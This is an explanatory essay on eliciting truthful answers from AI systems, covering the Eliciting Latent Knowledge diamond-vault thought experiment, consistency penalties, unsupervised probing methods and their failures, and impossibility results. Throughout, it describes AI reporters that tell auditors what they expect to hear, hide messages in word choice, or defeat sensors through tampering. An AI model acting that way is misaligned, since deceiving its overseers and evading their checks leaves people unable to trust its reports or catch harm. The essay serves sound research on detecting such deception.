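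Correlations between pairs of advisors can understate how often every member of a group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

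A majority vote can also do worse than a single good advisor. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These were mistakes rather than lies, but a model looking for a plausible lie might well choose that wrong answer too.

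Shared errors also weaken peer prediction. Under its theorem, an advisor counts as honest if it reports what it believes, even if the belief is false. Two advisors who share a false belief can score as well as two who know the truth, because they predict each other's answers equally well. If only one advisor knows the truth, it may appear to be lying.

Choosing advisors with different weaknesses helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

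Choosing models from different families helped less in the experiments of Gorbett and colleagues. They used detectors that read each model's internal activity to decide whether it treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated in different-family pairs (0.26) than in same-family pairs (0.36). But both models in a different-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind of detector, different-family pairs did slightly worse.

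An auditor can find some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In the models' written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

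## Lies that are consistent throughout

An advisor can keep a lie consistent by answering every question as though the lie were true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how developers could accidentally train an AI to do this.

### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't understand most of the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. The AI then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would look equally good if a thief took the diamond and left a convincing fake.

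To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

Two different reporters would get perfect marks in this training. A direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the predictor, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every simple break-in, but after a swap that no person could spot, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who mark the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better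 because it copies those mistakes.

The human simulator needs no motive to deceive. But Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the AI knows better, as when it correctly predicts the effects of a theft but denies that the theft happened. Such answers are lies if the AI believes what its predictor represents.

### Why more questions don't help

An auditor could ask whether the door opened, whether anyone touched the pedestal and whether the diamond still sparkles. The auditor can check the answers only against the video, each other and general knowledge about doors and diamonds. The human simulator uses the same video and general knowledge, so it gives the answers the auditor expects and passes every check whose answer the auditor could work out from the video.

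Ordinary liars have to remember what they have made up, but the human simulator can work out each answer from scratch, even in separate conversations. It draws on the auditor's beliefs about the room, which are mostly consistent. People's beliefs contain some contradictions, and a perfect simulation would repeat them, but an auditor with the same beliefs will probably overlook them.

Better-informed auditors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person tamper with the camera and then tell the trainers what really happened. A reporter could get these cases right by looking for every trick a person might think of. It would still fail to report a trick that relies on something nobody knows, such as an innocent-looking pattern of memory use that corrupts the camera's software.

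### Training for consistency

A penalty for inconsistent answers might steer training towards the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. Two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that a person could see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one may be a human simulator.

Their more precise example concerns correlations. Suppose the vault fends off 1% of thieves, and in another 1% of break-ins someone tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. But when the AI's plan includes the odd pattern of memory use, the rate of tampering is 49%. The auditor can see the pattern but doesn't know it matters.

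With such plans, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who sees this, and thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally rare, will consider each explanation about 50% likely. Averaged over all such plans, the person therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. Since either explanation alone accounts for the diamond appearing safe, the person hardly ever concludes that both happened.

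| Plans with the memory pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's answers make tampering and safety look like alternatives, although nothing in the vault connects them. An auditor who penalised this unexplained correlation would favour the direct translator.

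A dishonest reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. This requires finding where the auditor's expectations about the video are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues reply that a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as a model of the auditor's understanding, a model only twice as large as the auditor's could find many of the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

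They suspect that cheating is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might make honesty much easier than cheating.

Another proposal penalises reporters that give plausible answers with many different predictors. A human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor, while a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking which predictor it is reading and giving nonsense answers if it finds the wrong one. That check is easy if the predictor has a short description, such as a few laws of physics applied to a huge number of atoms.

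Developers could also use consistency to fill in part of the reporter. They might specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor's calculations for something that fits. They could then test what they find against everything else people know about diamonds. However, "whatever people would take for a diamond" fits the same facts, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is a simple way to rule it out.

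"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its most promising approach as asking why the answers are consistent. A direct translator says that the diamond is in the same place a minute later because the predictor tracks an object that stays put, while a human simulator says so because it looks for a consistent explanation of the video. The paper has no counterexample to this idea, but it also has no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency, so there was no method to test.

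### Proposals from the prize competition

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that rewarded reporters for giving more variable answers. If the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is real or fake, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers.

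A reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. It can list the situations a person would consider possible given the video, then use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one. Sometimes it would describe a safe diamond and sometimes a clever theft. Each story would be plausible given the video, but would not depend on whether the diamond was there.

Other entrants rewarded answers that help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random stories should be less useful for this, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words or in answers that nobody can check. Some entrants therefore added consistency constraints, so that the reporter could not make up each answer separately. The Alignment Research Center replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have little connection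 to anything else, so a reporter could invent them freely to carry a message. It still awarded prizes to these entries because this counterexample needs an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

Another prize-winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the room in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the picture goes up between two frames. The human simulator then switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the events in the room are almost the same as on the previous attempt. But honest answers can also change suddenly. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" greatly changes its meaning while barely altering the list.

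### Looking for the truth inside a model

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity could try to examine that activity instead of relying on the model's answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that uses consistency to find where a model represents truth and doesn't need to be given the correct answers.

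It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's activity for each statement as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this loss:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

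The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since the probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by assigning 50% to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activity separately for "Yes" and "No" statements, so that the probe doesn't simply learn to recognise the last word.

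Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to mislead the model, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe could recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own answers are false.

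### Any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms of the loss. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would.

Take any such feature, for example whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss even though it only detects whether the number of letters is even.

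The second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. On any question, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ reverses the probe's answer. This doesn't change a slightly corrected version of the loss, which treats high and low probabilities alike, so someone could reverse any selection of answers without making the probe score worse.

The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model film reviews and trained probes to tell whether each was positive. They then added a randomly chosen sentence to each review, saying that a character called Alice thinks it is positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. With a model trained to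 follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues got a similarly clear result only after repeating Alice's opinion several times.

Whether an auditor believes a statement is a yes-or-no feature, like whether the statement is true, so a probe that tracks the auditor's beliefs can have as low a loss as one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a person it simulates.

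### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by adding a second requirement. Besides being free of contradictions, a set of true-or-false labels should let the model predict each label from all the others. If the labels follow one concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, each should be easy to predict from the rest.

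Internal coherence maximization gives a set of labels the score αP − I. P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

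The table compares the accuracy of models that learned from these labels, models that learned from reference labels, and contrast-consistent search. The reference labels are correct answers, except in the third row, where they are crowd workers' opinions.

| Task | Reference labels | Coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
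| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The last task is the most relevant to an auditor who knows less than the advisor, because people got only about 60% right. A method that only reproduced people's judgements would have scored no higher. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant this way, and on average it matched one trained on human labels.

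The method can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. In a test by Wen and colleagues, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing. Removing logical consistency from the method lowered accuracy on the misconceptions task only moderately. It mattered more for comparing replies, where the search without it nearly always gave every example the same label, much like the program that passes the linearity test by always answering 0.

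Labels that match what a person would believe can also predict each other well, so a high score doesn't rule out a human simulator. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the model's expectations before training are close to the process that generates the real data. An auditor without the right answers can't directly check whether this condition holds.

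Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods under harder conditions. They included a method that produces labels about as accurate as coherence maximization's with less compute, but didn't run coherence maximization. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods predicted political leaning better than factual correctness, even when prompted for correctness.

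The methods also struggled when lies were rare. Canavan and colleagues trained them on computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested how well they picked out malicious ones. Only one method, a probe trained on correct answers to simple number comparisons, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On a mixture of maths and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no right answer, as about the maths.

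Repairs have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features from a model's activity before the search for truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this and also combined many probes, but neither reliably solved the problem. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

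### What training on answers cannot guarantee

In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some training method solves the problem even in the worst case. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues ruled out one large class of methods in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a network of causes and effects, some of which the trainers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely.

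The first result is encouraging. In suitable environments, when a sufficiently capable AI with enough information answers honestly, its answers are always truthful. Trainers who reward correct answers therefore also reward honesty, at least on questions they can grade.

The other results concern questions that trainers can't grade reliably. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code contains errors. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible in training will predict the engineer's verdict instead of reporting its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, a more general form of the human simulator.

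Suppose instead that the engineer marks everything correctly in training but would miss subtler errors in harder code. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful AIs may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that favour one by examining the AI's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its trainers describe the world with the same concepts, which leaves out part of the original problem.

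A penalty for contradictions gets around the theorem only if an honest AI can avoid the penalty better than an evaluation simulator can. Whether it can depends on how hard it is to keep a false picture consistent.

### The cost of a false picture

Lying consistently could be very hard. If an auditor compares answers across randomly chosen situations, a dishonest reporter has to make each answer fit with the answers it would give in an enormous number of other situations, while an honest reporter can use calculations that the predictor has already done. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, answering honestly might then be the easiest way to pass the checks.

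They also explain why lying consistently might take less work, relative to honesty, as an AI becomes more capable. How much work it takes to simulate people depends mainly on how complicated their understanding is, while translating the predictor's calculations can take more work as the predictor grows. But the benefit of reusing those calculations may grow too, so theory alone doesn't settle the question.

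The experimental evidence is indirect. In the experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues, a follow-up question exposed a much smaller share of o1's lies than of two other models' lies. Because o1 was built to reason at length, this suggests that better reasoning makes lies easier to maintain, though a single follow-up is a weak test. Greater capability in the model may instead help an auditor who can look for what the model knows. Wen and colleagues found that their method did moderately worse than correct labels on the misconceptions task with a model of 8 billion parameters, but matched them with one of 70 billion. Neither experiment involved a model that had learned to simulate its auditor across many related situations.

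New sensors also make deception harder. A thief who wants to fool a second camera, a scale under the pedestal and a visiting jeweller has to deal with each of them, whereas a false answer takes only words. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes keeping some sensors out of the planning process, so that the AI doesn't choose plans based on how they look on those sensors.

But one act of tampering might defeat all the sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a case in which someone disconnects all the cameras and machinery from the real vault and connects them to a convincing simulation. No later test that uses this equipment would reveal the tampering. A more capable AI might manage this more easily, but it would still take far more control over the world than giving a false answer does.

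Later events can also expose the lie, for instance when the owner tries to sell the diamond. That is too late to save this diamond, but it can protect other vaults that the same AI guards. Late discovery helps much less if the first undetected failure does irreversible harm.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspicious if any of them reported tampering, even if most did not. They would do this because most bad reporters would probably say what a person expects to hear.
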